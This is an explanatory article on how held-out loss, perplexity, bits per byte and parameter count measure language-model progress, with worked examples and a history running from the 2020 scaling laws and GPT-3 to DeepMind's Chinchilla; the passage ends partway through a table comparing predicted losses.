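# Held-out loss and parameter count as measures of progress in language models

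## What held-out loss and parameter count measure

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Researchers have often used held-out loss and parameter count to describe progress in these models. Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training. Parameter count is the number of adjustable weights in the model. Both numbers are easy to quote but also easy to misread, because their meaning depends on the text and unit used for the loss and on which weights the parameter count includes.

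### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce prediction with an unfinished sentence: "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Most people would expect blue, green or clear to come next, and nobody would expect refrigerator. A language model expresses these expectations as probabilities. A separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each position, the model takes in the tokens so far (the context) and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities sum to 1.

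To score the model, an evaluator runs it over a real text, looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, takes minus the logarithm of each probability, and averages. The result is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the four tokens of "The water is blue":

| Token | Probability | Loss in nats (natural log) | Loss in bits (base-2 log) |
|---|---|---|---|
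| The | 1/16 | 2.77 | 4 |
| water | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| is | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| blue | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Total | 1/1024 | 6.93 | 10 |
| Average per token | | 1.73 | 2.5 |

The four probabilities multiply to 1/1024, the probability of the entire sentence, shown at the bottom of the probability column. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so the loss is the negative log probability of the whole text divided by its number of tokens. The logarithm also penalizes confident errors heavily. If the model had given "blue" a probability of 0.001, that one token would have added 6.91 nats, about as much as the whole sentence did before, and the average would have risen to 3.11.

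Loss is measured on held-out text because a model that had memorized the test text would score very well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), for example, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for testing from a web collection of about 23 billion. Because the loss is an average, very common strings can dominate it and obscure differences on rarer ones. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit many kinds of text, addresses this by also measuring the loss separately for each item in the vocabulary.

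### Nats, bits, perplexity and bytes

One nat is about 1.443 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats per token. In the example it is 5.66, which represents the same uncertainty as a choice among 5.66 equally likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that assigned them equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats per token.

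Perplexity carries the same information as the loss, but it can make a gain look larger. A drop in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 nats is a 5% reduction, but it lowers perplexity from 7.39 to 6.69, a 9.5% reduction.

Comparing loss per token can be more seriously misleading, because different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A longer token carries more text, so it is usually harder to predict. Suppose two models predict the same text of one million bytes. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an unaccented English letter takes one. Model A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and averages 4.4 bytes per token, while Model B has a loss of 2.2 nats per token and averages 5.0 bytes per token.

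| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.2 nats |
| Bytes per token | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Tokens in the text | 227,273 | 200,000 |
| Total loss | 454,545 nats | 440,000 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.656 | 0.635 |

B's loss is 10% higher per token but about 3% lower over the whole text, because B makes fewer predictions. The last row is the fair comparison. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) notes that the information in a test set is the same however the text is segmented, so the total loss can be divided by a property of the text, such as its length in bytes, instead of by the number of tokens.

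*The Pile* (2021), which introduced an 825 GiB collection of mostly English text for training and testing models, adopted bits per byte for this reason. Bits per byte equals the loss in nats per token multiplied by the number of tokens per byte and divided by the natural logarithm of 2. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produces 0.29335 tokens per byte on this collection, or about 3.4 bytes per token. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives a rough figure of four bytes per token for English. The 3.4 figure is lower partly because the collection includes computer code and mathematics, which the tokenizer cuts into shorter pieces.

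Losses in bits per byte are not comparable across different texts. The Pile's creators measured the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 0.53 bits per byte on background sections of US patents and 2.02 on a set of generated mathematics problems. Comparisons between languages are also unreliable. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that the same content can take more bytes in one script than in another, which changes the figure even if a model predicts the content equally well.

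Even on one English text, bits per byte is less neutral than its reputation. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored models that had learned nothing and gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability. If the unit were independent of the tokenizer, all such models would tie. They did not: on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best, and two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size, 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte. The cause is that a tokenizer built from real text already holds common words as single tokens, so even a blind guess over its vocabulary favors ordinary writing. (A tokenizer that simply chops text into blocks of equal length gains nothing this way, and a blind guess then costs exactly 8 bits per byte.)

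The test on untrained models cannot show how much of that head start survives training. The comparison of A and B still holds if it is read as a comparison of two complete systems, including their tokenizers, but the whole difference cannot be credited to the network. Fewer bits per byte also need not mean better performance on tasks. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that when only the tokenizer varied across 85 trained models, the correlation between bits per byte and scores on four standard tests was never stronger than 0.30.

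### Why loss has a floor

The best possible loss on human text is above zero, since more than one word can reasonably follow most openings. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the relation for next-token prediction as an exact identity:

expected loss = entropy of the next token given the context + divergence of the model from the true distribution

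Entropy is the average uncertainty that remains for a predictor who knows the true probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two match.

A small case shows the two terms at work. Suppose that after a certain context "blue" follows 70% of the time and "clear" 30%.

| Model's probabilities for blue and clear | Entropy | Divergence | Expected loss |
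|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 nats |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.693 nats |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.765 nats |

The overconfident model in the last row ranks the two words correctly but still scores worse than the coin toss above it. No model can achieve a loss below 0.611. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) describes the same limit using an imagined omniscient predictor, which is given the process that generates the data and still incurs a loss equal to the entropy. The loss above this limit is the reducible loss, the only part that a better model can remove.

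The lowest loss a predictor can reach depends on the text and on how much context the predictor may use. Someone who sees only the word "the" knows less about what follows than someone who has read the preceding chapter. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) treat this floor, the entropy, as a series of values, one for each context length, which fall as the context grows. In their theory, the gap between the entropy at a given length and its limit for very long contexts shrinks as a power of the length. They estimated the exponents at about 0.33 for simple machine-written stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia articles. If those exponents held throughout, each doubling of the context would close about a fifth of the remaining gap on the stories and a sixth on Wikipedia. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026)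 describes the limit, called the entropy rate, as the value that an ideal predictor's loss approaches as context grows without end.

Context also affects measured loss in practice. A model can take in only so many tokens at once, so evaluators often split a long document into chunks and score each one separately. The model then predicts the first tokens of each chunk with almost no context, which raises the loss. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that this favors models that accept longer contexts, since their documents need fewer cuts. Information from outside the document can also reduce the lowest achievable loss. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates uncertainty that more information would resolve, such as a fact the model could look up, from uncertainty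 that no information would resolve, such as matters of taste in creative writing. A larger model with the same input cannot remove either kind.

We cannot calculate the two terms of the identity from a measured loss alone, because the true probabilities are unknown. Counting does not recover them, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length, so almost any long context occurs once and has one recorded continuation. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore used the losses of trained models as upper bounds on the entropy. A loss of 0.65 bits per byte means that the entropy of that text, given the same context, is probably no higher than about 0.65, but determining whether it is 0.6 or 0.3 requires a further argument.

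### Parameters, training tokens and compute

A parameter is a number inside the network that training adjusts. Most parameters are entries in large matrices that the network multiplies its internal representation of the text by. In the transformer, the network design that Kaplan and colleagues studied, the parameter count depends mainly on how many layers the representation passes through and on its width, meaning how many numbers represent each token. The standard layout has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.47 billion.

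The formula leaves out the embeddings, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The network first looks up the row for each incoming token. With a vocabulary of 50,257 and a width of 1,600, the table adds 80 million parameters, a small share of the total. In a model with 2 layers and a width of 128, however, the table has 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the network only 0.4 million. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their counts because loss then followed a single trend across models of different depths. With embeddings included, loss also appeared to depend on the number of layers. Two valid parameter counts for the same small model can therefore differ by a factor of more than ten, depending on whether they include embeddings.

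Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each weight should change takes roughly twice as much arithmetic again. That makes about six operations per parameter per token, or

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. The rule leaves out some work that grows with context length, and it assumes a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token. Passing 23 billion tokens once through the 1.47-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. The same budget would train a model of twice the size on half as many tokens, so parameter count alone does not reveal how much training a model received.

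Researchers often describe how the loss depends on these quantities with a power law, in which multiplying a quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95 when neither data nor training time limited the model. At that rate, a loss of 3.00 nats per token would fall to 2.52 with ten times as many parameters, 2.11 with a hundred times as many and 1.77 with a thousand times as many. Each tenfold step adds ten times as many parameters as the last but lowers the loss by less. These losses lie on a straight line when plotted against parameter count with logarithmic scales on both axes.

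A pure power law heads toward zero, which the entropy forbids. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, accordingly used a power law plus a constant:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here L is the loss, x is model size, data or compute, and x₀ and α are fitted numbers. L∞ is the irreducible loss, the value that remains when x grows without limit. If L∞ were 1.5 and each tenfold increase in x halved the rest of the loss, the total would fall from 3.00 to 2.25, then 1.88, then 1.69, and the line on the logarithmic graph would bend. The fitted L∞ can be read as the entropy of the text only on the assumption, which Henighan and colleagues state openly, that a transformer of unlimited size, with unlimited data, could match the true distribution exactly. Their fits produced usable constants for images, but they wrote that even the largest language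 models of the time could not yield a meaningful estimate for language.

Parameter count describes the size of the network, which engineers set before training, so a network with random weights has the same count as the finished model. Held-out loss measures how well the model predicts a chosen text, so it changes during training and with the choice of test text. A claim of progress based on either number raises the questions of what the number measured in that case and how easily someone could have improved it without making a better model. For loss, it also matters how close the model already was to the lowest possible loss on that text.

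## GPT-3 and the first scaling laws, 2020

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published formulas that predict a language model's held-out loss from its parameter count, the amount of its training text or its training compute. In May, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and a loss close to what the formulas predicted. Parameter count and loss could stand in for each other only under certain conditions, though for a time they seemed interchangeable. Parameter count became the more famous measure, although the formulas were for predicting loss.

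### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 "karma", the site's score for approval by other users. They mainly measured loss, in nats per token, on held-out pages from the same collection.

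The results followed three power laws, one for each resource that might limit a model's performance. Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| What limits the model | Fitted loss | Effect of doubling it | Effect of ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | × 0.95 | × 0.84 | about 9,000 times |
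| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | × 0.94 | × 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute (C), spent in the best way | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | × 0.97 | × 0.89 | about 1 million times |

The first formula gives a loss of 2.30 nats per token for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.93 for one with 15 billion. These gains are small for such a large increase in size, but they are easy to detect. Doubling a 1.5-billion-parameter model should lower its loss by about 0.12 nats, whereas Kaplan and colleagues estimated that runs differing only in their random seed end about 0.02 nats apart.

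Each formula carries a condition. The one for parameters applies to models that have more text than they need and have trained on it for long enough. Only then does size stand in for loss. To describe models that are short of text, Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

N_c, D_c and the two exponents are fitted numbers. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the text grows. Once the second term is much the larger of the two, adding parameters hardly changes the sum. The fitted values give these losses, in nats per token:

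| Parameters | Loss with 1 billion training tokens | Loss with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| 100 million | 2.96 | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 2.79 | 2.32 |
| 10 billion | 2.75 | 1.95 |

The constants in this fit differ slightly from those in the first table, and the last row is for a model larger than any that Kaplan and colleagues trained. With unlimited text, every tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 16%. With 1 billion tokens of text, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers it by less than 2%. Someone who knew only the parameter counts would expect the same gain in both columns. To keep the full 16% reduction, the text has to grow about fivefold for every eightfold increase in parameters.

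The parameter law also applies to one kind of network, the transformer. A transformer's shape had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of about the same size. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, matched transformers of equal size on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Kaplan and colleagues also tried recurrent transformers, which pass the text through the same weights several times. These had a slightly lower loss than ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters, but a slightly higher one for the same compute.

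Kaplan and colleagues also measured their models' loss on Wikipedia, books and general web pages. The losses there were somewhat higher but fell along nearly the same curve as models grew, which made the laws seem less likely to be peculiar to a single collection of text.

### Why the advice favored size

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues strongly favored larger models because they needed fewer tokens to reach any given loss. In their fits, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text.

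The same reasoning led Kaplan and colleagues to recommend stopping training early. Researchers usually trained a model until its loss had nearly stopped falling, which Kaplan and colleagues took to mean within about 2% of its final value. They calculated that a model with 2.7 times as many parameters could reach the same loss with 65% less compute if training stopped when its loss was still about 10% above its final value. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. OpenAI used this analysis in planning GPT-3, though other researchers shifted the balance back toward data in 2022.

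Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. They expected the trends to break down at some larger scale, because text has an entropy above zero and the loss cannot fall below it. They left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on tasks that people care about.

### GPT-3 and the continued trend

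For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest is usually called GPT-3. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture, of which 60% was filtered text from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and 22% was WebText2. The rest came from two collections of books and the English Wikipedia.

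All eight GPT-3 models processed the same number of tokens, so training compute rose in proportion to parameter count. At six operations per parameter per token, the 125-million-parameter model took about 2.6 petaflop/s-days and the 175-billion-parameter model about 3,640. Parameter count therefore determines training compute within this family, and comparing the models cannot separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more compute.

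Brown and colleagues plotted validation loss (the loss on a held-out part of the training mixture) against compute, adding six even smaller models with as few as 100,000 parameters. The trend that Kaplan and colleagues had found continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure. Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long essay on what GPT-3 implied, gives the fitted line as

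L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

with C in petaflop/s-days. It yields 2.57 at 1 petaflop/s-day, 2.06 at 100 and 1.73 at 3,640, the compute of GPT-3. The line describes efficient use of compute. A small model that goes on training for 300 billion tokens is past the point where a larger one would have made better use of the same budget, and should end above the line.

Compute predicted GPT-3's loss better than parameter count did, even though GPT-3 made parameter count famous. The earlier compute law gives 1.76 for the same budget, almost the same as the value on GPT-3's line. The parameter law gives 1.60 for a model of 175 billion parameters, which is too low because the law assumes unlimited text and full training. GPT-3 had neither. Under the overfitting rule of Kaplan and colleagues, a model of that size would need about a trillion tokens to train fully. The value on GPT-3's line is about 8% above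 the parameter law's, close to the 10% at which they had advised developers to stop training. The two papers used different test text, so the match is only approximate.

The curve could still have been misleading if GPT-3 had memorized its training text. To check, Brown and colleagues removed validation text that also appeared in the training data. Training loss was somewhat lower than validation loss, but the gap grew only slightly with model size, so they attributed most of it to a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

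### Whether lower loss brought better answers

A model might lower its loss by learning quirks of its training text that are useless elsewhere, such as the standard wording of web pages. Brown and colleagues raised this concern but reported that falling loss went with consistent gains across a broad range of language tasks. They mostly tested the models "few-shot", putting solved examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt before a new problem, without changing their weights.

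Arithmetic showed the sharpest contrast between model sizes. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time, and other kinds of problem less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and about 25% on four-digit addition. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, and the model's mistakes included failing to carry a 1. Under the parameter law, the same increase in size lowers loss by about 18%, which would not have led a reader to expect such a jump in arithmetic.

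In a second test, each model wrote short news articles from real headlines, and about 80 participants per model tried to distinguish them from articles by journalists. Guessing would give a score of about 50%.

| Parameters | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Share of articles people identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.6 | 76% |
| 350 million | 7.3 | 61% |
| 760 million | 16 | 68% |
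| 1.3 billion | 27 | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 56 | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 140 | 60% |
| 13 billion | 270 | 55% |
| 175 billion | 3,640 | 52% |

People generally found text from larger models harder to detect as machine-written, though they detected the 760-million-parameter model's text more easily than that of the model half its size. On multiple-choice analogies from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, the largest model scored 65.2%, over 10 points higher than the 13-billion-parameter model and above the 57% average of college applicants.

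Scores on some tasks did not track the loss. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about chance, at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, every model below 175 billion parameters scored at chance, and the largest model improved only on the hardest of three sets of questions. None of the models could recover a word from its reversed spelling.

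These results are good evidence against the strong form of the worry, because learning the quirks of web text would not teach a model to add three-digit numbers. A weaker form remains, since no one could have predicted from the loss alone which tasks would improve, or when. Brown and colleagues suggested one possible reason, which is that the training objective gives every token equal weight, whether it is a comma or the answer to a sum. They expected that scaling up prediction alone would eventually reach its limits.

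### Branwen's argument about the last bits

Branwen made a much stronger claim about the loss. He argued that a model can lower it only so far by learning superficial patterns, and that lowering it further requires understanding. He gave figures in bits per character, which he described as illustrative.

An untrained predictor needs 8 bits for each character. Learning that "e" is common and "z" is rare lowers this to about 5. Spelling lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together lowers it to just under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, each improvement takes more training and lowers the average by less. Branwen gives the example of a sentence about a woman named Janelle, where the next pronoun should be "she". A model that always gets such pronouns right saves less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that guesses.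 Correctly treating a character as dead ten sentences after the death saves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

Yet these rare errors are the ones that people would call failures to understand. He wrote that people reach about 0.7 bits per character, so a model with a higher loss must still be missing something that people use when they read, such as knowledge of causes or of other people's intentions. A model that predicted every text as well as people can would be missing nothing. He compared the rare errors with rare human decisions, since almost everyone handles ordinary decisions equally well but a single rare one can change the course of a person's life.

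The argument "never struck me as convincing", Branwen wrote, because it describes an ideal predictor, which training might not produce. He thought that learning the subtle patterns might take more text than exists, that the models might be far too small, or that the transformer might be the wrong design. A model might also keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples, which GPT-2 had hardly done, and because its loss was still falling as predicted.

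The argument is persuasive about the end point but much less useful for interpreting an actual loss figure. If, on the argument's own premise, understanding lowers the loss by only ten-thousandths of a bit, the average loss is a poor way to detect it. The difference of 0.02 nats per token between otherwise identical training runs is about 0.007 bits per character, dozens of times larger than the gain from keeping track of who is dead. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in such abilities, and a model could lower its loss by learning more names and dates instead.

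His scale also cannot be compared directly with GPT-3's loss, which is per token. WebText2 has about 4.3 characters per token. If GPT-3's validation text is similar, 1.73 nats per token is about 0.58 bits per character, nominally below his human figure. The two figures come from different texts, so they do not show that GPT-3 predicted better than people, and they cannot be used to measure the remaining gap.

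### Did GPT-3 halve GPT-2's loss?

Branwen also wrote that GPT-2 had a loss of about 3.3 on held-out WebText, the earlier version of WebText2, and that GPT-3 "halved that loss to ~1.73". He asked what a further reduction of about 30% might bring, if halving it had already brought so much.

The two figures are almost certainly in different units. For GPT-2 he read a perplexity of about 10 off a graph and took its base-2 logarithm, which gives 3.32 bits per token. For GPT-3 he took 1.73 from the fitted line. Brown and colleagues call the quantity on that line cross-entropy validation loss and do not name a unit, but there is strong evidence that it is in nats. They present their curve as a continuation of the one by Kaplan and colleagues, who state that their losses are in nats and whose compute law gives 1.76 nats for GPT-3's compute budget. If 1.73 were in bits, it would equal 1.20 nats,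 about a third below the earlier trend, which is too large a gap to fit Brown and colleagues' description of a slight departure.

The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, which is also what the parameter law gives for a model of GPT-2's size. Put in matching units, the comparison looks like this:

| Unit | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Branwen quoted them (bits, then nats) | 3.32 | 1.73 | 48% |
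| Nats per token | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
| Bits per token | 3.32 | 2.50 | 25% |
| Perplexity | 10 | 5.6 | 44% |

GPT-3 nearly halved the perplexity, but it lowered the loss by only about a quarter. Anyone who mistook this for a halving of the loss could have caught the error with the scaling laws. Under the parameter law, halving the loss should take about 9,000 times as many parameters. GPT-3 had 117 times as many as GPT-2, which should reduce the loss by 30% at most.

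Even the figure of 25% mixes two texts. GPT-2's loss is for WebText, and GPT-3's is for a mixture made up mostly of Common Crawl, which may be easier or harder to predict. Brown and colleagues reported two results that allow a comparison on the same text. One is for the Penn Tree Bank, a collection old enough to predate the modern internet, which they used because most of the usual test sets had turned up in GPT-3's training data. Perplexity fell there from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3. In nats that is a fall from 3.58 to 3.02, or 16%. The other is LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage, and the passage is chosen so that the word depends on much earlier text. Perplexity fell from 8.63 to 3.00 without any solved examples, and the loss from 2.16 nats to 1.10. So GPT-3 did halve GPT-2's loss on a test built around long-range context, though some LAMBADA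 passages were also in its training data. (Brown and colleagues found that leaving these out barely changed the score.)

The correction does little damage to Branwen's larger point. He projected a further 30% reduction by extending GPT-3's line to a thousand times as much compute, where it gives a loss of 1.24. Both losses in that comparison are in nats, so the correction doesn't affect it. The corrected numbers make the next step slightly larger than the last one, where his had made it smaller, and so his question about what it might bring becomes more pressing.

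The significance of a 25% reduction in loss also depends on the lowest possible loss. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from this minimum would be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and that a small decrease in it might bring a large improvement in quality. If the minimum for this text were 1.0 nats per token, a figure chosen only for illustration, GPT-3 would have cut the distance from 1.30 to 0.73, or by 44%.

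### Why 175 billion became the headline

The abstract of Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper gives the model's size as 175 billion parameters, "10x more than any previous non-sparse language model", but includes no loss figure. The introduction also traces the field's recent history by parameter count, from a model with 100 million parameters through GPT-2's 1.5 billion to one with 17 billion.

The most likely reason for reporting parameter count rather than loss is that parameter counts could be compared directly across laboratories. Each group measured loss with its own tokenizer and held-out text, and no earlier model had a score on GPT-3's validation set. A loss of 1.73 would also have needed an explanation of the unit, the text and the fact that lower is better. The parameter count made the advance sound bigger too, because a tenfold increase in parameters is more impressive than the 16%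 reduction in loss that the parameter law associates with it. Finally, the work of Kaplan and colleagues had given researchers a respectable reason to treat size as a sign of quality.

The GPT-3 paper contains evidence that parameter count is a poor way to compare models from different families. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was nearly eight times as large as RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model, yet Brown and colleagues estimated that both took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days to train, because RoBERTa-Large had processed far more text. The same version of GPT-3 also beat Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, the largest earlier model listed in the paper's introduction, at predicting the last word of passages in LAMBADA. Solved examples in its prompt helped by showing that the answer should be a single word.

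## Chinchilla against larger models, 2022

After GPT-3, other laboratories built larger models but trained them on about the same amount of text. In March 2022, DeepMind published evidence that these laboratories had been using compute inefficiently. Its new model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's previous largest model and took about as much compute to train. But Chinchilla predicted text better and scored higher on most tasks, so ranking the two models by parameter count would have put them in the wrong order.

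### Two larger models with no more text

In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind described six transformers with between 44 million and 280 billion parameters, and called the largest Gopher. All six trained on 300 billion tokens from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news articles and code. With the amount of text held fixed, size clearly helped. Gopher beat the smaller models in 55 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It averaged 60.0%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and 25% for guessing.

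Rae and colleagues fitted a power law to the losses of their models with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and Gopher's loss was noticeably higher than the power law predicted. They suggested that either Gopher had trained on too little text or the power law stopped holding at that size.

Microsoft and Nvidia built a still larger model, Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) called it the largest such model they knew of, excluding sparse models, which use only part of their weights at a time. They trained it on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter, and it reached a final validation loss of 1.85 nats per token on its own mixture of text. GPT-3's fitted line gives 1.73 on GPT-3's own text. The two losses are not directly comparable because they were measured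 on different texts, and comparing them anyway would rank GPT-3 above a model with three times as many parameters and nearly three times the training compute.

### Finding the best size for a budget

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training tokens to get the lowest loss. A model trained with this split is called compute-optimal. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

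In one method, the researchers trained each size of model four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. They then used the training curves to find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had processed.

In another method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" set nine compute budgets and, for each, trained models of many sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens. For each budget, the graph of final loss against model size was U-shaped, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text. The lowest point on the curve marked the best size for that budget.

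Finally, they fitted a formula for loss to the results of all these runs and calculated the best balance from it. The three methods gave similar answers:

| Method | Best model size grows as | Best number of tokens grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

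A developer with ten times the compute who followed the training-curve estimate would make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of the extra compute to make the model larger. The training-curve and fixed-budget estimates both give roughly 20 training tokens per parameter at the model sizes of interest. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Gopher on 1.1.

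Hoffmann and colleagues first compared the two rules at a modest budget of 10²¹ operations. Kaplan and colleagues' rule gave a model of about 4.7 billion parameters, and the new rule gave one of about 2.8 billion. They trained both, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Chinchilla's results

The three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. Chinchilla, at the top of that range, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from MassiveText.

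Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. The loss fell from 0.691 to 0.667 bits per byte on web pages, from 0.377 to 0.337 on computer code, and from 0.656 to 0.548 on old books from Project Gutenberg. The average reduction was about 5%. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that some of the improvement might be artificial, because Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include the test passages. They therefore put more weight on tasks where this was less of a concern, such as MMLU.

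| Test (percent correct) | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Gopher, 280 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 | |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| HellaSwag, likely continuations | 80.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| Winogrande, ambiguous pronouns | 74.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 83.7 | 79.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
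| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection, the average rose from 54.4% for Gopher to 65.1% for Chinchilla. Toxicity hardly changed despite the lower loss. An automatic classifier gave Chinchilla's unprompted text an average toxicity score of 0.087 and Gopher's 0.081.

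Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than size and amount of training data. It also had a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), a slightly different tokenizer and a more precise stored copy of its weights. On a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimizer and the extra precision clearly improved the result by themselves, so some of Chinchilla's advantage probably came from these changes. This is less of a problem for the small test at 10²¹ operations, because its two models differed mainly in size and number of tokens.

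### A formula with separate terms for size and data

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the loss in nats per token on MassiveText, N the parameter count, including embeddings, and D the number of training tokens. They fitted it to training loss, which works as an estimate of held-out loss here because the models met almost no text twice. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which they took to correspond to the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Because the terms simply add up, the formula shows which of the two is holding a model back.

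| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.99 |
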